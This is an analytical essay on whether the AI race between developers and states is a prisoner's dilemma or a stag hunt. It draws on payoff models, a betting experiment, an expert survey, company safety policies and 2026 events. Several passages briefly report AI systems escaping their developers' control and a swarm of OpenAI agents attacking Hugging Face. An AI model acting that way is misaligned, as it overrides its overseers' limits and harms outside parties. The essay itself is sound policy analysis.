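With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12. A shared cost of 5 then makes this a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 20 makes it a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma is therefore only one of two possible results, despite the report's title. The temptation is smaller here than in the other model because hurrying only raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and the country that comes second still gets something.

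### How sure each side would have to be

A stag hunt makes a lasting agreement possible, but each side still has to decide whether to trust the other. In the philosophy teacher's model, racing instead of holding back improves a side's prospects by (1 − p)W, whatever the rival does. It adds the danger pd only if the rival is holding back, because otherwise the danger exists already. So if r is the probability that the rival holds back, a side should hold back only if

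r × pd ≥ (1 − p)W, or r ≥ (1 − p)W/(pd).

With W = 1 and d = 9, a side needs to be 44% sure its rival will hold back when p is 20%, and 81% sure when p is 12%. The table shows how the required confidence changes with the size of the harm.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Catastrophe 2 times as bad as winning is good | 9 times | 99 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | races regardless | races regardless | 19% |
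| 12% | races regardless | 81% | 7% |
| 20% | races regardless | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% | 1% |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* claims that with a ninefold harm, p "only needs to be 10%" for an agreement to be feasible. An agreement could hold at that level once both sides trusted it. But at exactly 10%, each side would have to be certain that its rival would comply, and no inspector can provide that certainty. The post mentions that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Anyone who accepted the low end of that range and the ninefold harm could tolerate very little doubt about the other side's compliance.

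The fear of losing matters here too. It makes holding back against a racer worse, though it doesn't move the threshold. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the assurance needed at p = 20% would rise from 44% to 71%. Katzke and Futerman give a more extreme example. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and that it considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction. It will then build even though it is 80% sure that China will hold back, because it would need to be more than 90% sure to hold back itself.

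Katzke and Futerman are nevertheless optimistic, because they think mutual restraint is so much better than a race that it could work even if verification were far from perfect. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0 by mistake, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side did.) With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for each side if it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will do the same. That threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is set as high as 10, and a government that thought it could win the race safely would not accept that number.

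The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse. This explains well why neither side will stop first. But the argument compares racing with holding back alone, and racing is also the better choice in that case in a stag hunt. To show that agreements are hopeless, the argument would have to show that a state would break one even while its rival was keeping it.

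### Cheating, and how soon anyone notices

In the basic prisoner's dilemma, each side chooses once. When two parties play repeatedly with no known last round, they can often sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate against cheating. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that this doesn't work for AI. Overfishing shrinks the catch, so cheating gains less every year and everyone can see the damage. A lead in AI may grow with time, rivals can't easily see it, and the first to build AGI may end the game. The essay therefore calls AGI a permanent prisoner's dilemma, though it concedes that the game moves towards a stag hunt if racers expect to lose control of what they build.

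Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, which ends whenever AGI arrives. With the values that gave a prisoner's dilemma above, hurrying is worth 12 and the shared loss is 5. Both countries could promise to be careful, and to hurry for good if either breaks the promise. If the income from AI products along the way is the same whatever they do, a country that cheats gains the 12 only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but it brings on the loss of 5 either way. If the chance of AGI arriving in that time is 10%, cheating gains 1.2 on average and loses 5, so both countries keep their promise even in this prisoner's dilemma. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance is above 42%.

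The danger of a breakout depends on how far a cheat can get before anyone notices and reacts. The threat of retaliation is a strong deterrent if reaching superintelligence takes years of visible construction. But it would deter little if a project close to the goal could finish in a few secret weeks, as Aschenbrenner fears, so an early agreement may collapse once a project nears superintelligence.

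Income before AGI arrives also matters. Abraham and colleagues find cooperation easier to sustain when careful development earns more than hurried development during that period. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, careful development earns less. Two unsafe players make 2 each per round, while two safe players make 1 each. But unsafe players can lose everything at the end, and once the chance of that passes about 13%, two safe players do better over the whole race, although unsafe play is still tempting in every round.

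A cheat who is caught halfway may lose the race, but the philosophy teacher's model assumes that a side racing alone always wins. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on computer chips that could help states keep such agreements, drops that assumption. It sets the value of an intact agreement at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If winning is worth 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 20%, cheating is worth 1.6 times the cheat's chance of winning, so it is better than keeping the agreement only if that chance is above 62.5%. Inspectors would therefore have to catch a cheat early enough for the other side to have a good chance of catching up, but not necessarily on the first day.

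Inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat may also see military secrets, and a state may prefer a race to that risk. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. They admit this could change if developers learned to train such a system with much less computing power or across many scattered sites.

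### Uneven rivals, a second AI and a crowd

Real rivals are seldom evenly matched. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning if both race, with W = 1 and d = 9 as before. Both sides still gain from breaking an agreement only if p is below 10%, since either would win if it raced alone. But if p is below about 6%, the favourite would rather both sides raced than both held back, which makes the game a deadlock for the favourite. At p = 20%, both sides want an agreement, but the favourite has to be at least 56% sure that its rival will hold back, and the weaker side only 24%. This is because racing against a rival that also races is worth more to the side that will probably win. The weaker side may therefore have to accept closer inspection than its rival does, which would be awkward to negotiate. The two sides may also disagree about p, and if either thinks it is below 10%, trust alone won't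 sustain an agreement.

The model also assumes that whoever finishes first can stop any later AI from doing harm. If the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe too, joining a race would add to the danger. Suppose the loser's AI is as likely to escape control as the winner's and nobody could stop it. With p at 20%, the total risk when both race is 36%, and each side's payoff falls from −1.80 to −3.24. Holding back against a racer gives −2.60, so a side should hold back even if it knows its rival is racing. With these values, that is true whenever p is above 11%. If the winner could stop the loser's AI half the time, it would be true above 22%. The post's author accepts in a comment that dropping this assumption can make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. Grace (Time, 2023) compares the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints because another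 person might sprint makes the ice more likely to break.

In another of Grace's models, restraint can be the best response to a rival that races, because safety research spreads. She supposes that the rival puts everything into speed, that half of one side's safety work also benefits the rival, and that working only on safety cuts that side's chance of winning from 50% to zero. She gives an unsafe AI only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The side still does best by working only on safety, because its research makes the rival's AI half safe. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research, and Grace says the models probably aren't very good, but they do show that "they are racing, so we must" needs an argument.

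Extra competitors make assurance harder because one racer is enough to create the danger, so each party has to trust all the others. Suppose that at p = 20% a party will hold back if it is 44% sure that nobody else will race. With four rivals who decide independently, each of them has to be about 82% likely to hold back, and with nine rivals, about 91%. Companies under one government needn't decide independently, since a single law could bind them all. A competitor who thinks the risk is below its threshold will race however much the others reassure it, so they would have to coerce it or change its mind, while among themselves they might need only assurance.

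The competitors are also already racing. In a stag hunt, this is like everyone hunting rabbits. No one should switch to the stag alone, so someone has to propose that they all switch together. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, because it could propose that both slow down and the United States would agree.

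## What does the evidence show about competition and safety?

The models show what developers would do if they had certain payoffs, but not whether competition makes real developers less careful. Nobody can compare accidents in the same AI industry with and without competition, so the evidence comes from volunteers playing a game for money, from expert opinion, and from what AI companies have done and how they explain it.

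### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also led the work on evolutionary models of the race, had pairs of strangers play companies racing each other online. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won £2, or each got £1 if they tied. Players also earned a few pence per round, and Unsafe paid more than Safe.

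A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything the race had earned him. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. The rules imply these average earnings for a player in a nine-round race whose rival always chooses Safe:

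| Player's choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe every round | £1.18 | £1.18 | £1.18 |
| Unsafe once | £2.18 | £2.06 | £1.99 |
| Unsafe every round | £2.19 | £0.97 | £0.24 |

Always choosing Unsafe is a bad strategy under the higher caps, but choosing it once is worthwhile even at 90%, because it wins the race by half a step for a 10% risk. If the rival does the same, both take a risk and they tie. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each player is tempted to be slightly less careful than the other.

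Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, and that players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Domingos and Han added the 10% cap later.

| Cap on the risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round | Players from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
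| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

Players chose Unsafe more often under the 10% cap, but the lower risk may not be the reason. Domingos and Han recruited the three groups at different times and from different mixes of countries, and the difference is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

The rival's last move mattered more. Suppose a player who has just chosen Safe is equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe next if the rival also chose Safe. If the rival chose Unsafe instead, the player's chance of choosing Unsafe rises to about 65%, according to the paper's main estimates. Another analysis, which Domingos and Han had planned in advance, allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the chance rises to only 57%, and the effect narrowly misses the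 usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players who happened to be paired together.

The paper takes its title from a weaker finding. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who had fallen behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. If that player's chance of choosing Unsafe starts at 50%, dropping one step further behind raises it to about 57%. This result is narrowly statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and Domingos and Han examined it only after their predictions had failed. The effect also reverses for a player who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, with the same step lowering the estimated chance of another Unsafe choice from 50% to about 46%. Over whole races, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, as one would expect because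 Unsafe is faster.

The rules also gave players who had fallen behind an extra reason to choose Unsafe. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn a few more pence. A real company can cause a disaster even while it is behind.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more careful people would be without one. Nobody risked much more than £2, and all the harm fell on the player who took the risk. Rivals couldn't talk, sign a contract or complain to a regulator. A company facing bankruptcy may feel far more pressure than these players did, while a company with lawyers, a reputation and a safety team may take fewer risks. The most useful result is probably that players tended to match each other's moves. If developers do the same, a careful one might be able to reassure its rivals,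 as in a stag hunt. But the players saw each other's last move after every round, and AI developers rarely see their rivals' choices so clearly.

### What the experts fear

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to what they expected by 2030. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would count as catastrophic.

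The experts rated each risk twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the danger. They rated competitive dynamics, the study's name for the AI race, as severe as the highest-rated risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
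|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for the other three. They therefore seem to think institutions could do a good deal about the race. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences, because they left the efforts vague and the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

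The experts' written reasons fairly closely match the view that the AI race is a coordination failure. One compared AI companies to car and chemical manufacturers and expected them to release products they knew were likely to do great harm. Another traced several kinds of catastrophe to companies cutting corners to keep up. A third pointed out that a company that automated the whole economy could make trillions of dollars but would never have to pay for human extinction. Each company's recklessness therefore endangers the employees of all the others.

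A more hopeful expert thought the industry could avoid the worst accidents with only "a little bit of coordination". Developers could jointly own an insurance company, which would set minimum standards and give them a way to police one another. No developer wants a public backlash against the whole industry, so each has some reason to join. The expert was less certain about international coordination, which would involve governments.

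These ratings are poor evidence that competition causes unsafe development. The definition the experts were given described developers and states as racing and "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the question already included the causal link. An expert who doubted that link could still give the risk a low rating.

The choice of experts may also have raised the rating. Experts scored only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so those who scored competitive dynamics were mostly people who had thought a lot about AI races. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick their three main concerns from all 24 risks, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, with 27%. Many of the paper's 188 authors also served as experts. The Anh Han is one of the authors, so the survey, the experiment and the evolutionary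 models are not entirely independent of one another.

Saeri and colleagues add that specialists in a danger tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The study is good evidence that many people who work on AI risks take the race seriously, but it gives little reason to prefer 16.6% to, say, 5%.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy contained a promise that a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have an incentive to break. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did.

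Anthropic dropped an earlier safety commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to adopting the industry-wide measures alone. The policy attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

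The difference between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations grows as AI becomes more capable. For AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation. For AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that no user or insider, including the chief executive, could use it to cause one. At that level, Anthropic plans to monitor its development work closely, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results, but it does not guarantee that these steps will be enough.

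This looks like a coordination failure, even at a company that takes safety unusually seriously. But Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It had not paused and then been overtaken by a careless rival. The change is evidence that its managers expected caution to put the company at a competitive disadvantage, though they could be wrong.

Rivals were not the only reason, either. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) described three problems:

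- Tests could not settle whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the protections that the old policy might have required at higher levels were very hard for one company to provide. The announcement cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

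A company with no competitors would still have trouble with all three. It would find the tests just as hard to interpret, and it would need the same help against foreign spies. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A monopolist, however, could wait for the results before building the next model. Competition may therefore make a scientific problem worse without causing it.

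The policy's earlier history also provides some evidence against the diagnosis. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its first demanding set of protections, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and found that it could do so alone at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy. Anthropic credits its own example and calls this a "race to the top". The other companies may have been responding to the same public and political worries, but either way, three rivals became more careful, at least on paper, without a binding agreement.

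The new policy still includes some promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would take advantage of its rivals' caution, so Anthropic is in effect claiming to be in a stag hunt. That claim would be more reassuring if the policy were harder to change. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, for a total of nine in less than three years. Some of those revisions may well have been improvements, but competitors deciding whether to rely on a promise have to consider how easily Anthropic can change it.

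OpenAI had made an allowance for rivals ten months before Anthropic did. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how it tracks and prepares for capabilities that could cause severe harm. When OpenAI announced the revised framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision soon afterwards.

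A sensible argument for such a rule is that a strict limit on OpenAI's model prevents less harm once a rival's model gives everybody the same dangerous help. The risk is that companies each relax a little in response to one another until all their safeguards are far weaker than when they started. OpenAI's last condition would prevent this if "more protective" means more protective than the rival and OpenAI kept to it. The rival would still be less careful than OpenAI, so it could not cite OpenAI's adjustment as a reason to relax further. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. The provision shows that OpenAI was preparing for pressure from careless rivals, which is weaker evidence than a case in which such pressure led it to remove a safeguard.

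Both companies also have an interest in explaining their policies this way, because "we would be more careful if our rivals were" sounds better to the public than "we would like to sell more". The explanation may be true, but a company that simply wanted fewer restrictions would give the same one, and we can't tell from the text of a policy which kind of company wrote it.

### Slowing down without an agreement

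Companies' actions are harder to fake than their statements, and some of their actions in 2026 do not fit easily with the view that the AI race is a coordination failure. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after AI systems had got out of their developers' control. OpenAI later shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. No binding agreement required these decisions, and neither company could be sure that its rivals would wait.

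So competition can't be forcing every developer to go as fast as possible all the time. The race could still be a coordination failure, however, because competition may prevent long delays even if it allows short ones. For instance, a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival would use up only about a sixth of its lead by pausing for two weeks, but would fall three months behind if it paused for six months.

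It also matters why the companies stopped. They may have been worried about catastrophe and willing to give up some of their lead to avoid one. Their lawyers may have worried that a company that changes nothing after its product harms outsiders will look negligent if it happens again. The companies may also have worried about losing business customers, who would have good reason to avoid an AI that does not stay within its limits. Or the pause may have caused little disruption, if staff could work on other things in the meantime. Several of these motives could have been present at once, but only the first shows that a company prefers to move more slowly for the sake of safety.

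The length of a pause could help show why a company paused. A company that cares mainly about legal liability or sales would probably restart once it had fixed the fault, while one worried about where the technology is going would have reason to wait longer, or to slow down work unrelated to the incident. Neither pause in the summer came close to the many months that useful restraint might take.

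It is hard to tell whether rivals gained from the pauses. Two of the strongest competitors paused parts of their work in the same summer, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone. Both were still among the leading developers in December, but they could have lost some customers, researchers or months of progress without losing that position. Any such losses would be difficult to separate from the normal fluctuations of a fast-changing business.

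The companies paused after embarrassing public failures, whereas the promise Anthropic withdrew concerned future models whose dangers nobody had yet seen. The models of liability and reputation would predict roughly this difference, with competition leaving companies quite willing to respond to visible accidents but much less willing to bind themselves against a disaster that may come without an earlier accident to warn them. A few decisions by two companies can't establish this pattern, but it would be worrying, because a catastrophe could be the first clear sign that a model was dangerous.

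On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay with three proposals for slowing the AI industry down. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him as writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He did not call for a halt, and he added that progress would "still seem fast". By the next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and leaders at Google had agreed with him, which Martin considers even more remarkable than the essay.

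Martin describes the companies' view of their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If an assurance would be enough to make both slow down, they are in a stag hunt instead. By publicly asking everyone to slow down, the companies told one another that they might be willing to do so. That is a reasonable first step in a stag hunt, and they would lose very little by asking even if they didn't mean it.

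Following through on the statements would be costly in the stock market. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the statements. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. This was a real concession because OpenAI would have to wait longer for the money, but it could still go on building AI at full speed.

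Pressure from investors complicates the view that the AI race is a coordination failure, because only some of that pressure comes from competition. Shareholders fear that a company that slows down will lose its market to a rival, but those who paid for rapid growth would also be unhappy with a slower monopoly. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of the American economy in 2027, and he expects a commercially harmful decision by these companies to affect the whole country. An agreement among developers to slow down would protect each of them from being overtaken, but it would not help the investors, lenders and builders who had counted on the faster pace.

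By early December, Anthropic had also delayed its next model by six weeks, again without a binding agreement. Six weeks is long enough to hurt a company's business but too short for many of the slower safety studies, including the kind of laboratory trials that Anthropic says new models keep overtaking.

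## Do the competitors want to slow down at all?

In the philosophy teacher's model, one side's gain is the other's loss. Two evenly matched sides therefore gain nothing on average by racing and still face the danger, so both are bound to prefer mutual restraint. Many people who build AI would reject the assumption that one side must lose. They expect AI to cure diseases and make most of the world richer, including people whose company or country comes second. Someone who expects that may prefer racing to mutual restraint.

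### A prize for the losers too

Suppose that a superintelligence brings each side a benefit B if it stays under control, whoever builds it. As before, winning also gains one side W at the other's expense, and with probability p the winner loses control, which costs each side d. When both race, the possible gain and loss of W cancel out, and each side expects

(1 − p)B − pd.

This is better than nothing when p is below B/(B + d), which is 10% if B = 1 and d = 9. Adding W = 1 gives the full set of payoffs.

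| Outcome for one side | p = 5% | p = 15% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 1.45 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| Both race | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −0.45 | −1.35 | −1.80 |

At 5%, the game is a deadlock. Each side races regardless of what the other does, and both prefer that outcome to mutual restraint, so the race is not a coordination failure. At 15% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is a stag hunt.

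Two developers could agree about everything except p, which one puts at 5% and the other at 20%. The first thinks the race is going well, while the second thinks it is a tragedy but races anyway, because it expects to lose 1.00 by racing against a determined rival and 1.80 by holding back. Inspections would achieve nothing here, because the optimist doesn't want an agreement, though from outside this looks much like a coordination failure, since one of the companies says it wishes they could stop. To get an agreement, the pessimist would have to change the optimist's mind or buy it off. By their own estimates, the pessimist would gain 1.00 if both stopped and the optimist would lose only 0.50, so a deal is possible in principle, but it is hard to imagine what one AI company could pay another to give up superintelligence.

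Competitors who can't agree to stop might still agree to slow down. Holding back in this table means that nobody ever builds the AI and both sides lose the whole benefit, whereas going slower would only delay the benefit. If going slower cut the risk from 5% to 4%, even the optimist should be willing to give up about a tenth of the benefit in exchange.

Delay would harm people whom AI could have helped sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or roughly 0.4% of the world's population. Even on this very hopeful assumption, the delay would save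 more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who is neither callous nor reckless could still oppose it because they doubt that developers would do anything useful with the year.

### What the heads of the companies expect

When an interviewer asked Amodei in September 2025 to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). "Really, really badly" could also include disasters that most people survive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20%. It also quotes Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high". Pichai is still optimistic because he thinks people become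 more likely to rally against the risk as it rises.

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the risk of extinction from AI is "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess. She, Amodei and Sam Altman all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the danger alongside nuclear war.

These estimates are high enough to make a preference for restraint believable, but they don't prove one. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint only if a catastrophe is more than three times as bad as success is good. At 20%, the ratio has to be more than four. Most people who imagine everyone they know dying would probably put the ratio higher than that. An executive who also imagines the end of disease and poverty might not, and nobody has asked the company heads what ratio they would give.

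Amodei has since backed away from his number. In a September 2026 CNN interview, he said he used to give such probabilities as an easy way to express "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high", as NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports. He now says the chance is very low if the industry and governments take the right paths and could be higher than the usual estimates if they take the wrong one, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. This answer is more useful than a single percentage for judging whether the race is a coordination failure. An agreement would lower the risk from that of a hurried path to that of a careful one, so a developer who thinks the difference is large has a good reason to want an agreement.

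This answer is also convenient for somebody who intends to keep building. In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that people can change the size of the risk by how they build AI, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front to set a good example. Mowshowitz thinks that the example leads other companies to race to superintelligence too, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

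Amodei's account of his own views complicates the claim that the race is a coordination failure. He writes that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a pause, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He changed his mind over a few months in 2026, as AI began to speed up AI research and after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. So for about three years, the head of a leading developer did not want a general slowdown, even if his rivals would have agreed to one. He did support regulation during that time, and he may have wanted particular precautions that competition made difficult. But from his point of view, the industry's failure to pause in 2023 can't have been a coordination failure.

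He also now wants something narrower than a slower path for everybody. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, provided companies in democracies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He told CNN that if "we" go too slowly, the wrong people will end up in charge of the technology. A rival offered these terms might reasonably see them as a request to stay behind.

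Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei without endorsing his whole plan. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the matter for weeks, and Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Musk's company xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026, thinks the two companies race for different reasons. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but are "locked in a race" to be first. If he is right, Anthropic is the pessimist in the table and OpenAI is closer to the optimist. But Coxon is only one former employee, and Altman's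 public statements since then don't fit his description well. He also said that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private, which would make their published estimates too low.

Lobbying is better evidence of what companies want than interviews are. A company that wants everyone to slow down, and is only afraid of doing it alone, should ask for laws that bind both it and its rivals. Amodei proposes principles for such a law in his second essay, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei opposes a broad federal measure to override state rules. But Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in August 2025 that has raised over $100 million for candidates who support a "pro-AI agenda", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. People don't usually spend that much to prevent rules they want. The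 fund predates the statements of September 2026, so its later spending will be better evidence of whether anyone has changed their mind.

### The most optimistic of many

Disagreement about risk can lead to a disaster even if nobody is racing. Suppose five developers care equally about humanity and don't mind which of them builds a superintelligence. Each studies the danger separately and will build if it estimates the risk at below 10%. The true risk is 15%, so all five would hold back if they knew it, but each has a one in ten chance of underestimating it enough to build. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%, or 65% with ten developers.

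When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic of them decides for all the others. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that it may apply to AI, because even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

The curse needs a different remedy from a race. A developer who goes ahead by mistake might listen to its rivals' evidence, but it has nothing to gain from their promises because it isn't afraid of them. If the five agreed to build only when at least three of them judged the risk acceptable, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 41% to less than 1%. This assumes their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful in an industry where people read the same papers and move between companies. Giving every developer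 a veto would block worthwhile projects too often. If the project were worth the risk and each developer had a one in ten chance of wrongly thinking it wasn't, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

In the real industry, the curse and the race probably make each other worse. People who lead or work at AI companies will tend to be more optimistic than others who have thought about the danger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% is unlikely to found an AI company, and employees who grow more worried may leave, as Coxon did. The most optimistic company then sets the pace, and competition gives the others a reason to follow it even if they think it underestimates the danger.

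### The people who carry the risk

Even if developers all agree with one another about whether to race, they may disagree with everyone else. Suppose the industry's success gives each developer the same shared benefit of 1 that it gives other people, plus profits and fame worth another 1. With d = 9 as before, developers prefer the race to restraint when p is below about 18%, but everyone else prefers it only when p is below 10%. If p is 15%, the race is worth +0.35 to a developer and −0.50 to a member of the public, even though they agree about the risk and a catastrophe would hurt them equally.

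The failure here is between the developers and the public. The public would have to act through a legislature, a court or some other body that can penalize the developers.

Public support for slowing AI down is harder to establish than campaigners on either side suggest. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard much about extinction, and that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views.

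None of this measures how fast people want AI to develop. A person can think AI threatens humanity and still want their own country to build it first, and someone who resents a data centre for raising their electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence. People also look at posts they disagree with. A useful poll would ask people to choose between speeds and would mention what they might have to give up, such as earlier cures or a lead over China.

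Axios compares the risk from AI with that of flying. If Boeing's head of safety announced a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, hardly anyone would accept it. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because passengers, unlike people exposed to the risk from AI, can decide whether to board.

### Who says there is a race with China?

Governments are competitors too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". A government might say this because it expects great benefits and little danger, which would make the race a deadlock from its side. Or it might believe, perhaps wrongly, that China will race regardless.

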